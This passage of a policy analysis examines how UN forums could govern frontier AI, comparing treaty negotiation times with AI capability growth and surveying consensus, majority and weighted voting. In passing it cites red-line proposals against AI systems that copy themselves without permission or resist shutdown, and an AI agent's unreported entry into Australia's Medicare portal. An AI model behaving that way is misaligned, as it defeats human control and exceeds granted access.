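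A text that nobody opposed is also harder to disown. A government that let it pass can't claim that others outvoted it, and critics at home and abroad can quote the text against it. Courts sometimes cite that consent too. In 1970, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on friendly relations between states without a vote. Nicaragua later sued the United States for supporting armed rebels, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had accepted the ban on the use of force as a general rule, relying partly on American consent to the declaration. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

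Offering a veto to secure a government's participation makes sense for the United States and China. It makes less sense for the many governments whose cooperation on training rules is not yet necessary, because giving each of them a veto adds a possible objector without adding much protection.

Keeping a powerful state in a forum is useful only if the state eventually accepts some restraint there. Russia has stayed in the CCW and has twice used its seat to force the members into informal meetings. Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, told AFP that consensus merely "makes everyone equally unhappy". He thinks there will probably be no treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028.

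## How long UN negotiations take, set against the pace of AI

Rain Liivoja's doubt that a weapons treaty will exist by the end of 2028 suggests another possible drawback of universal membership. Even if 193 governments can agree on limits for frontier AI, the limits may come too late. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among all of them is "almost impossible". That is too gloomy, since universal forums have finished treaties on subjects from the high seas to outer space, but most of those treaties took years.

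The durations in the table start in the month when governments decided to negotiate a text or, for the test-ban and space treaties, began work on one. For autonomous weapons, they start at the first meeting.

| Process | Start | Adoption | Entry into force | Months from start to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-seas biodiversity agreement | June 2015 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 96 |
| Cybercrime Convention | December 2019 | December 2024 | Needs 40 ratifications; states could sign from October 2025 | 60 |
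| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025, without its annex on sharing pathogens | Needs 60 ratifications; states cannot sign before they adopt the annex | 41 |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | Missed its target of 2024; a further session failed in August 2025 | None | No text |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 32 |
| Autonomous weapons talks | May 2014 | None; experts have until 2028 | None | No text |
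| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 30 |
| Founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 22 |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | December 1966 | October 1967 | 6 |

The seven finished texts took a median of 32 months to adopt. They are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and counting from a different starting point would change several of the durations. For example, a UN working group had been studying the high seas since 2006, and the Outer Space Treaty drew on a declaration that the General Assembly adopted in 1963.

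Adoption doesn't make a treaty binding. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it, and after 30 years nine of them, including the United States and China, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. A treaty on frontier AI could stall in the same way if it required both countries to ratify, but if it took effect without them it would not cover the companies that matter most.

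In the three fast cases, a small number of states drafted the agreement or were the first to sign it. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft of the Outer Space Treaty, and a group of twelve governments prepared the IAEA's statute before about 80 states approved it. Only two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day.

### What makes talks long

The number of parties is a likely reason that negotiations take so long. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. They estimated that, among countries with similar incomes and openness to trade, doubling the number of parties made ongoing talks about 36% less likely to conclude at any given moment (2^−0.642 ≈ 0.64). Talks that spanned different regions were only about half as likely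 to conclude at any given moment as talks within one region.

Every case was a trade agreement, so the subject stayed roughly the same. Moser and Rose also tested how much the parties exported to one another, a crude measure of the stakes. This made no measurable difference to how long talks took, and the effect of the number of parties hardly changed. But that effect shrank by about a fifth and lost statistical significance when they accounted for whether the EU, the United States or a trade bloc was a party. Their data also exclude talks that failed.

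World trade talks have grown longer as membership has grown. The first round of tariff talks, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But the later rounds also dealt with harder subjects, such as services and patents. The early rounds fit the pattern less closely, since 38 countries finished one in seven months and 26 countries later took 16 months over another.

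Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements on different subjects and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. If that holds for AI, a UN proposal would help more with incident reporting or testing standards than with anything governments regard as military.

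High stakes can slow negotiations even between two parties. The first American–Soviet agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons took 30 months to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972, as long as the Montreal Protocol negotiations. The two countries' treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years, including a Soviet walkout. The number of parties probably matters most when decisions require consensus, because each additional member might hold out for better terms.

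### Twenty months in doublings

AI has been changing much faster than these negotiations moved. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time METR estimates a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR estimated, from data since 2024, that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 89 days. Later estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are closer to four months.

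The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, and its second session begins on 3 May 2027, about 20 months later. The number of doublings in that time depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time is right.

| Doubling time | Doublings between the resolution and the second session | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days, METR's estimate on data since 2024 | 6.9 | 120 times |
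| Four months, the later readings | 5 | 32 times |
| 196 days, METR's estimate on data since 2019 | 3.1 | 9 times |

METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the month of the resolution, at about three and a half hours. Five doublings would bring that to 112 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Meanwhile, governments at the second session are expected only to work towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The review that could lead to a firmer outcome may run until August 2028, nine doublings after the resolution.

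Nobody can check most of this growth yet, because METR has too few long tasks and considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. At four months per doubling, GPT-5's successors would have reached that limit in about nine months, and in May 2026 METR did report a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The trend beyond that point is an extrapolation. Over the eight years that the high-seas agreement took, it would turn a one-hour horizon into more than 8,000 years of full-time work, which is absurd.

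A horizon 32 times as long also doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous. The tests cover tasks with clear measures of success, and a model that fails half of them would often be useless to someone who has one chance to get an attack right. Danger also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. Some risks could grow more slowly than the horizon, but others could arrive suddenly, once a model can do the last step that attackers couldn't do. The UN's scientific panel warned that evidence may reach policymakers too late for them to act, Stokel-Walker reports, so a slow start would be harmful even if the trend flattened.

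### Ways to move faster

A treaty has to take effect before the danger it addresses arises and stay relevant afterwards, but it doesn't have to keep pace with every new model. Negotiators have some good methods for updating a treaty, but fewer for reaching one.

The best way to keep a treaty current is to put the details where members can change them without negotiating a new one. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Its members can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on its list, if necessary by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds them all without new ratifications. As scientists learned more about the ozone layer and companies found substitutes, members agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

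The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, lists chemicals in an annex. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The members agreed by consensus in November 2019 to add this family of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. The decision came 20 months after the attack, which is quick for a universal body but long enough for about five doublings in AI.

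An AI treaty could similarly have an annex with limits on computing power or a list of tests that a model must pass. But governments would be accepting limits whose effects they couldn't foresee, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members knew which chemicals they were regulating. A lower compute limit, for example, might one day cover work that is now routine in universities. The developer states would probably insist on a veto over changes or a right to opt out, which would weaken the annex.

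Leaving the updates to technical experts has similar advantages. The resolution that created the Dialogue also created the scientific panel, which published its preliminary report about ten months later. Experts can work this fast because 193 delegations don't have to approve their text. But the panel can only describe risks. Before experts could set binding limits, governments would have to agree to give them that power, which would bring back the initial delay.

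Provisional application can shorten the wait for an adopted treaty to take effect by letting governments follow all or part of it while they are still ratifying it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Parts of a treaty can also operate without legal force. The nuclear test-ban treaty is not in force, but a preparatory commission has built most of its planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. For AI, governments might set up a body to receive incident reports as soon as they adopt a text, though this would do little to stop a state that decided not to report.

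A short-term agreement may be quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, examined a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that bargaining took twice as long for those with no end date as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term. A plausible explanation is that governments fight harder over terms they may have to live with for decades, but short-term agreements may also cover easier subjects. An expiry date would suit AI, since negotiators would need to revise the terms anyway, but a company or state that disliked a two-year rule could wait for it to expire.

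A crisis can speed up negotiations far more than any of this. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one on emergency assistance and one requiring states to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. The notification convention took effect that October. It is the more encouraging precedent for AI because it requires the kind of notice Australia lacked in the twelve weeks after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

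The IAEA and the guidelines on reporting accidents that it had published the year before helped the negotiators in 1986. They also asked little of one another, since notifying neighbours is a much smaller burden than closing reactors. COVID-19 was a much larger disaster, but it did not produce a quick treaty. Governments decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement almost two years after the outbreak began, missed their first deadline of May 2024, and then adopted the text without the annex. That annex deals with costs, specifically what countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens should get in return, such as vaccines.

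An AI disaster might quickly lead to a treaty on reporting incidents, especially if governments had a draft ready. It would be much less likely to produce an early agreement on who must stop training, because such an agreement decides who bears the loss. A plan that depends on a crisis is also of no use if the first serious accident is the worst one.

### Whether clubs are faster

Clubs of countries can produce voluntary texts in a few months, and the UN can be just as quick. The G7 began its Hiroshima process on AI in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers in October. Britain announced the Bletchley summit that June and had its declaration by 1 November. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, after about three months of American-led negotiations.

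Binding texts take longer everywhere. The Council of Europe, which has 46 members, took about two years to draft its AI convention. The EU has 27 members and can decide by majority, but it still took 38 months, from April 2021 to June 2024, to adopt its AI Act. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered. Both durations are roughly in line with the 32-month median for the universal treaties. A fair comparison would need a club and a universal forum working on the same rule, and no such pair exists for frontier AI.

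A group of willing states can move faster by leaving out the unwilling ones. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in about a year, outside the consensus forum where the subject had stalled, but the largest military powers stayed out. According to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026), Baerbock recommended a similar approach for protecting children from AI. She said governments need not wait for a structure that all 193 states accept, and pointed to coalitions on climate change and human rights. This approach suits child protection because each government can regulate the services its own children use. A group formed to govern the training of frontier models would gain speed by excluding the United States, but it would leave out the state with most of the chips.

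### The deadline for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set governments a much tighter deadline. Launched by a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners in September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual session, it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI or build it to do. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers' examples include AI systems that decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, copy themselves without permission, or can't be shut down. They left the exact list to scientists and diplomats.

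The Call asked for operational red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments had about 15 months, less than any treaty in the table took except the Outer Space Treaty. The organisers' timetable was less ambitious than the Call. They hoped the scientific panel would publish a brief, governments would endorse some first red lines at the summit in India in February 2026, and the Geneva Dialogue would set out a list in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a group of ministers would invite or launch negotiations on a treaty. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would probably have only begun writing enforceable rules in December 2026.

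The Geneva co-chairs' areas of agreement did not include red lines. The red lines campaign's organisers report some progress elsewhere. They held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than 20, and say the same six areas of risk came up each time, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the campaign has an interest in finding agreement, and experts who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them.

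Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made this call in September 2026. Later that month, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI must remain under human control. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the Call's organisers helped to write, welcomed the leaders' statement and recalled the end-of-year deadline. It asked governments to open negotiations now on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them. But in the same week Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua reports in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

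The nearest thing to an agreement came from France in November. In the Paris Call for AI safety and security, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, one of the subjects on the red-lines list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helps run the red-lines campaign, said the text lacks teeth. By President Emmanuel Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, dpa-AFX reports in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which would leave out at least 175 UN members.

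By the last week of November, governments had announced no binding red lines for frontier AI and were very unlikely to agree on any by the end of December. This is weak evidence that the UN negotiates slowly, because governments never opened negotiations. US opposition would have been as much of an obstacle in the G7.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked states to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Speaking to reporters at the end of the summit, he asked only for discussions to begin, according to dpa-AFX. The weapons talks in Geneva will miss an earlier deadline of 2026, which he had repeated in September 2025 (UN News, 2025). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor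 would have to see the AI framework through. The new deadline falls in November 2027, a month after the review of the Global Digital Compact is due to begin.

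## What majority votes achieve when the developer states object

The General Assembly could adopt Guterres's framework by vote, without every government's agreement. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds. Abstentions don't count, so a text can pass with the support of far fewer than half of the 193 members. A Russian draft on AI passed one of the Assembly's committees that way in November 2026, despite objections from the United States.

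### What the Assembly can bind

The Assembly sets the UN's budget, creates new UN bodies and appoints people to them, and outvoted members have to accept the result. But it can only make recommendations about how states behave outside the organisation. If it voted to limit the size of training runs, the United States could ignore the limit without breaking the Charter.

Adopting a treaty by vote has a similar effect. The Assembly settles the wording and opens the text for signature, but each state then decides whether to join, and the treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it.

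Customary law offers a way around this because it can bind states that signed nothing. Its rules are those that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. Courts sometimes treat Assembly resolutions as evidence of that belief, as the International Court of Justice did in Nicaragua's case, but a divided vote is poor evidence. In 1961 the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and it later passed many similar resolutions. In 1996 the Court held that these resolutions had not established a rule, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A state that objects to a new customary rule from the start can also usually claim exemption from it.

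### The Russian draft of November 2026

Every member state can vote in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. On 24 November it voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, gives 42 abstentions, as do other Russian outlets. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, gives 47. It gives the same figure for a trade text approved at the same session, so one of the two may be a copying error.

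The draft passed narrowly on either count. Its supporters made up 58% of the states that voted yes or no, so it would have failed if it had needed two-thirds, and they made up 41% of the UN's members. Russia presented the text as serving developing countries, but at most 77 of the G77's more than 130 members can have voted for it, because its supporters included Russia and Belarus, which do not belong to the group.

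The 13-point draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's central role in coordinating the discussion of AI outside the military field. It also covers technology transfer, help for countries to develop their own AI, cultural and linguistic diversity, human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own digital systems. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru.

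Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said before the vote that his delegation had tried to address other governments' complaints. Those governments had accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. RAPSI reports that Russia removed the most contested passages.

The United States said the draft still favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the review of the Global Digital Compact) before the substantive discussions had taken place. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Japan,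 Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and writing the rules for it. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained on the development text because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

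Chumakov gave a different account of the opponents' motives, saying some of them did not want the text to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern about technology being concentrated in a few hands. The opponents' public statements can't settle whether he was right, because a government that disliked those clauses might have preferred to complain about procedure. Others may have been unwilling to support a Russian draft that North Korea had co-sponsored.

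None of the reasons EconoTimes reports concerned frontier AI risk. The published descriptions of the draft also mention no limit on what a company may train, so China could vote for it without restraining its own developers. The draft might even add to the risk by promoting wider access to AI, which could include open-weight models.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December and will probably adopt it, since the same 193 states vote in both bodies. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted all 39 of the committee's draft resolutions, eight by recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*.

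### From agreement to a divided vote

Only two years earlier, governments had agreed on AI texts without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution that the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China was among them. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, also by consensus, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports. Both resolutions were non-binding. When the Assembly created the scientific panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, said the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world", according to the UN.

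Military AI was more contentious from the start. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that another Assembly committee approved a text on it in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* includes a later resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems.

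| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Opponents include |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote | |
| July 2024 | Capacity-building | No vote | |
| November 2024 | Military AI (committee) | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Russia, United States |
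| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 experts | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States |
| November 2026 | The Russian draft (committee) | 79–57–42 or 47 | Canada, Japan, United States |

The table shows two kinds of American defeat, though it is not a clean measure of growing division because the votes differ in subject and sponsor. In February the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the experts, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel along with Russia and China, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. In November many of those allies joined the United States in voting no.

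The February vote is the clearest case in AI of a majority achieving something against a developer state's wishes. The panel needed experts and a mandate, which the Assembly could supply by itself, and the experts published their preliminary report by July. A majority could similarly pay for poorer countries to attend the Dialogue or set up a register of AI incidents, but it could not make OpenAI file a report with the register.

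### Votes that got round a veto

Majority voting has done more for treaties when the objectors were not the states that mattered most. The Arms Trade Treaty bars its members from exporting arms they know would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. The United States had insisted on negotiating it by consensus. On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used that rule to block the finished text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

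The nuclear test-ban treaty had a similar history. In August 1996 India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller forum in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia then brought the text to the Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all voted for it.

But the treaty could not enter into force until 44 states, including India, had ratified it. India could therefore still keep the treaty from taking legal effect, even though the vote had overridden its objection to the text. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and has never signed.

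In both cases, most of the powerful states had already accepted the text, or at least chosen not to oppose it, and the vote stopped a few others from blocking it. If Russia blocked a frontier AI treaty that the United States and China had accepted, the Assembly could adopt it anyway. The drafters would have to avoid the test-ban treaty's mistake by letting the new treaty take effect without Russia.

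The Cybercrime Convention is a closer match to the vote of November 2026, because Russia proposed it and Western governments opposed it. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on the treaty. Under the 2021 negotiating rules, the chair had to exhaust every effort at consensus before two-thirds of the states voting could decide.

This fallback rule changed what a lone objector could do. At the final session in August 2024, Iran called for votes on removing human rights safeguards, and large majorities voted to keep them. The negotiators then approved the text without a vote, as did the Assembly that December. Western governments had voted against holding the talks but took part and helped write the convention. Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony.

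According to published accounts, the Russian draft on AI does not begin treaty talks. But the cybercrime precedent may help explain why the EU objected to an attempt to influence a later process. Russia started the cybercrime negotiation with 79 votes as well.

### The nuclear ban and the objection from the frontier

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the hardest case for supporters of majority rule. The UN General Assembly authorised the negotiations in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did. The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

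The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promotes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, 11% more than the year before. They might have spent more without the treaty, but their budgets show no sign of restraint.

The same argument applies to frontier AI. A rule changes training only if the governments hosting the training enforce it, and losing a vote does not oblige them to. By Epoch AI's figures, a treaty that neither the United States nor China joined would cover about 18% of the computing power installed since 2022, and American companies own some of that. Governments hosting those companies' data centres could apply the treaty to them, but the companies could move the work to the United States.

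China voted for the Russian draft, but it would have little reason to accept binding limits while its stronger rival, the United States, refused them. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

### What a majority might still change

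Defenders of the nuclear ban reply that a treaty can stigmatise a practice even among states that refuse to join. The best evidence comes from two other weapons bans that major producers refused to join, including the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined it, yet in 2014 promised to stop using such mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The effect was fragile. In November 2024 the United States approved sending the mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

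The evidence is thinner for the nuclear ban itself. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. It dropped tobacco companies in the same announcement, so the treaty was probably not the only reason. Stigma might work for a narrow AI practice that few people would defend, such as building systems that resist being shut down. It is much less likely to attach to training large models, because hundreds of millions of people benefit from them when they use chatbots.

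Pressure on suppliers has had some success with cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 treaty that bans them, but the United States has not. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and a political environment that made foreign sales hard to get approved. The United States still had large stocks, and in 2023 it began sending some to Ukraine.

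A majority on AI would need suppliers on its side, and it currently lacks them. Japan, which makes essential materials and equipment for chip factories, voted against the Russian draft. The EU, which includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, objected to it, and Taiwan has no vote. Powerful states can also pressure their allies. Before the 2016 vote on the nuclear ban, the United States circulated a paper urging NATO members to vote no and to stay out of any negotiations. Nearly all of them stayed out. But the paper also warned that a ban could interfere with the alliance's nuclear planning, which suggests that Washington expected the treaty to have some effect.

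A majority may also gain bargaining power if its opponents expect the talks to go ahead without them. In the cybercrime case, the treaty would govern how foreign police request electronic evidence, much of which American companies hold. Staying away would have left other governments to write those rules. Opponents sometimes leave anyway, as the United States did when it walked out of the UN's tax negotiations in 2025. For AI, the majority's leverage would depend on whether it controlled something that American companies wanted, such as access to customers in India and Brazil.

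States can also join later. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined it in 2020. France abstained in 1968 when the General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and joined in 1992. Each treaty was already in force, so the newcomer did not have to reopen its terms. Even the shorter delay, seven years, is nearly twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. A finished text would be more useful if an accident changed the developer states' minds, because governments would otherwise have to start drafting then. To prepare for that, negotiators would have to write limits that American and Chinese engineers could apply.

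## Weighted voting, executive boards and double majorities

A universal organisation can keep developer states from being outvoted without giving all 193 states a veto. It can give some states more votes, leave decisions to a small executive board, or require a double majority, meaning a majority on two separate counts. Organisations that deal with money, nuclear energy, the seabed and the ozone layer have tried these methods, usually because a few states had most of the money or technology, or produced most of the pollution.

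### Votes for money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member pays in a quota, which the IMF calculates from the size, openness and variability of the member's economy and from its reserves. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs (the IMF's own unit) of its quota. Every member also gets the same number of "basic votes", which together make up about 5.5% of the total.

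Before IMF quotas doubled in 2016, the United States had a quota of SDR 42.1 billion and Tuvalu had one of SDR 1.8 million. Their quotas gave them 421,000 and 18 votes respectively, and each also received about 740 basic votes. The United States therefore had nearly 17% of all votes. Tuvalu had 0.03%, a negligible share even though basic votes had increased it about fortyfold.

Most IMF decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority of the votes cast. Certain larger decisions need 70% or 85% of all votes. Changing quotas takes 85%, so any state or group with more than 15% can block a change. The United States had 16.52% in 2019, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation (2019)*, and no other member is close to 15%. Several major decisions once needed 80%, but members raised the threshold to 85% in the 1970s as the American share fell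 towards 20%, so the United States kept its veto.

In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double quotas and shift votes towards emerging economies. By April 2015 most members had approved the reforms, but the United States had not, and its approval was essential (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress did not approve them until that December, which delayed them until five years after the governors' agreement. When the reforms took effect in January 2016, Brazil, China, India and Russia were among the Fund's ten largest members (IMF).

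Small states have little say in daily business either. Member countries, alone or in groups, elect the 25 directors of the IMF's Executive Board. A director who represents a group casts all the group's votes together, including those of any member that disagrees.

### Seats for the most advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gives technically advanced states guaranteed seats instead of extra votes. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35. It picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then, for any of eight regions with no state among the ten, the most advanced state in that region. The Conference elects the other 22, mostly by region.

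Governments disagreed from the start about who should sit on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board based largely on the agency's archives, describes the 1956 talks. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, argued that producers should have seats by right because the agency could not exist without them. India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. The same dispute could easily arise over AI, with chip-making countries in Belgium's place.

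The advanced states did not get a veto on the IAEA's Board. The agency's Statute, as printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), gives each Board member one vote and requires a simple majority for most decisions and two-thirds for the budget. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. The Board cannot impose sanctions, but it can report a state to the Security Council, where Russia and China do have vetoes.

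### Majorities on two counts

The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 text, given in UNEP's *Article 2*, required members to seek consensus before tightening limits on a chemical. If that failed, they could decide by a two-thirds vote, provided the states in favour accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of controlled chemicals.

Under the same article, the planned halving of CFC use would go ahead unless two-thirds of the voting members, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A group with just over a third of either the votes or the consumption could therefore keep the cut in place. An AI treaty could do the same by including a future limit on training that takes effect unless a large majority cancels it.

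The consumption test gave power to the industrial countries, which used most of the world's CFCs. India and China stayed out of the original treaty. In June 1990 members agreed to replace the test. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) kept the two-thirds vote but also required a majority of the developing countries to which the treaty gave extra time and a majority of all other members. The amendment took effect in August 1992, according to InforMEA's *The London Amendment* (1990). China and India joined within two years of the London meeting, though the new fund for poorer countries probably mattered at least as much to them as the vote.

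Members have always tightened the Protocol's limits by consensus, so nobody has tested either formula in an actual vote. The possibility of a vote may still have affected the bargaining, as the lawyer David Azoulay argues it does in other treaties, in Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, counts both states and contributions when its Council votes. A restructuring in 1994 replaced World Bank-style voting, in which votes follow each country's shareholding, after developing countries objected to it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 5–9 February 2024*, 2024). Under the GEF's rules of procedure, the Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, each representing a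 group of states (GEF, 2024). The Council seeks consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs support from 60% of the participating states and from donors who have given 60% of the money. No single donor has given 40%, so no state can block a decision alone. Donors also have influence because they decide every few years how much more to pay.

Campaigners want a similar rule for the IMF and the World Bank, under which major decisions would need a majority of both shares and member states (Bretton Woods Project, *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance*, 2020). The IMF already requires a double majority to amend its founding treaty, with three-fifths of the members holding 85% of the votes. The three-fifths requirement lets poorer members together block an amendment, as the United States can with its share of the votes.

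The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, has the most elaborate rule. Its Council has 36 members, some of them grouped into chambers by interest. One chamber has four large consumers of minerals. As UNCLOS Debate explains, another has four of the largest investors in seabed mining, a third has four countries that export the same minerals from land, and a fourth contains the remaining developing countries on the Council. The treaty text reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library requires the Council to try for consensus first. If it can't reach consensus, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of those voting and no majority against it in any chamber. Three states make a majority in a chamber of four, so three members can block a decision that the other 33 want.

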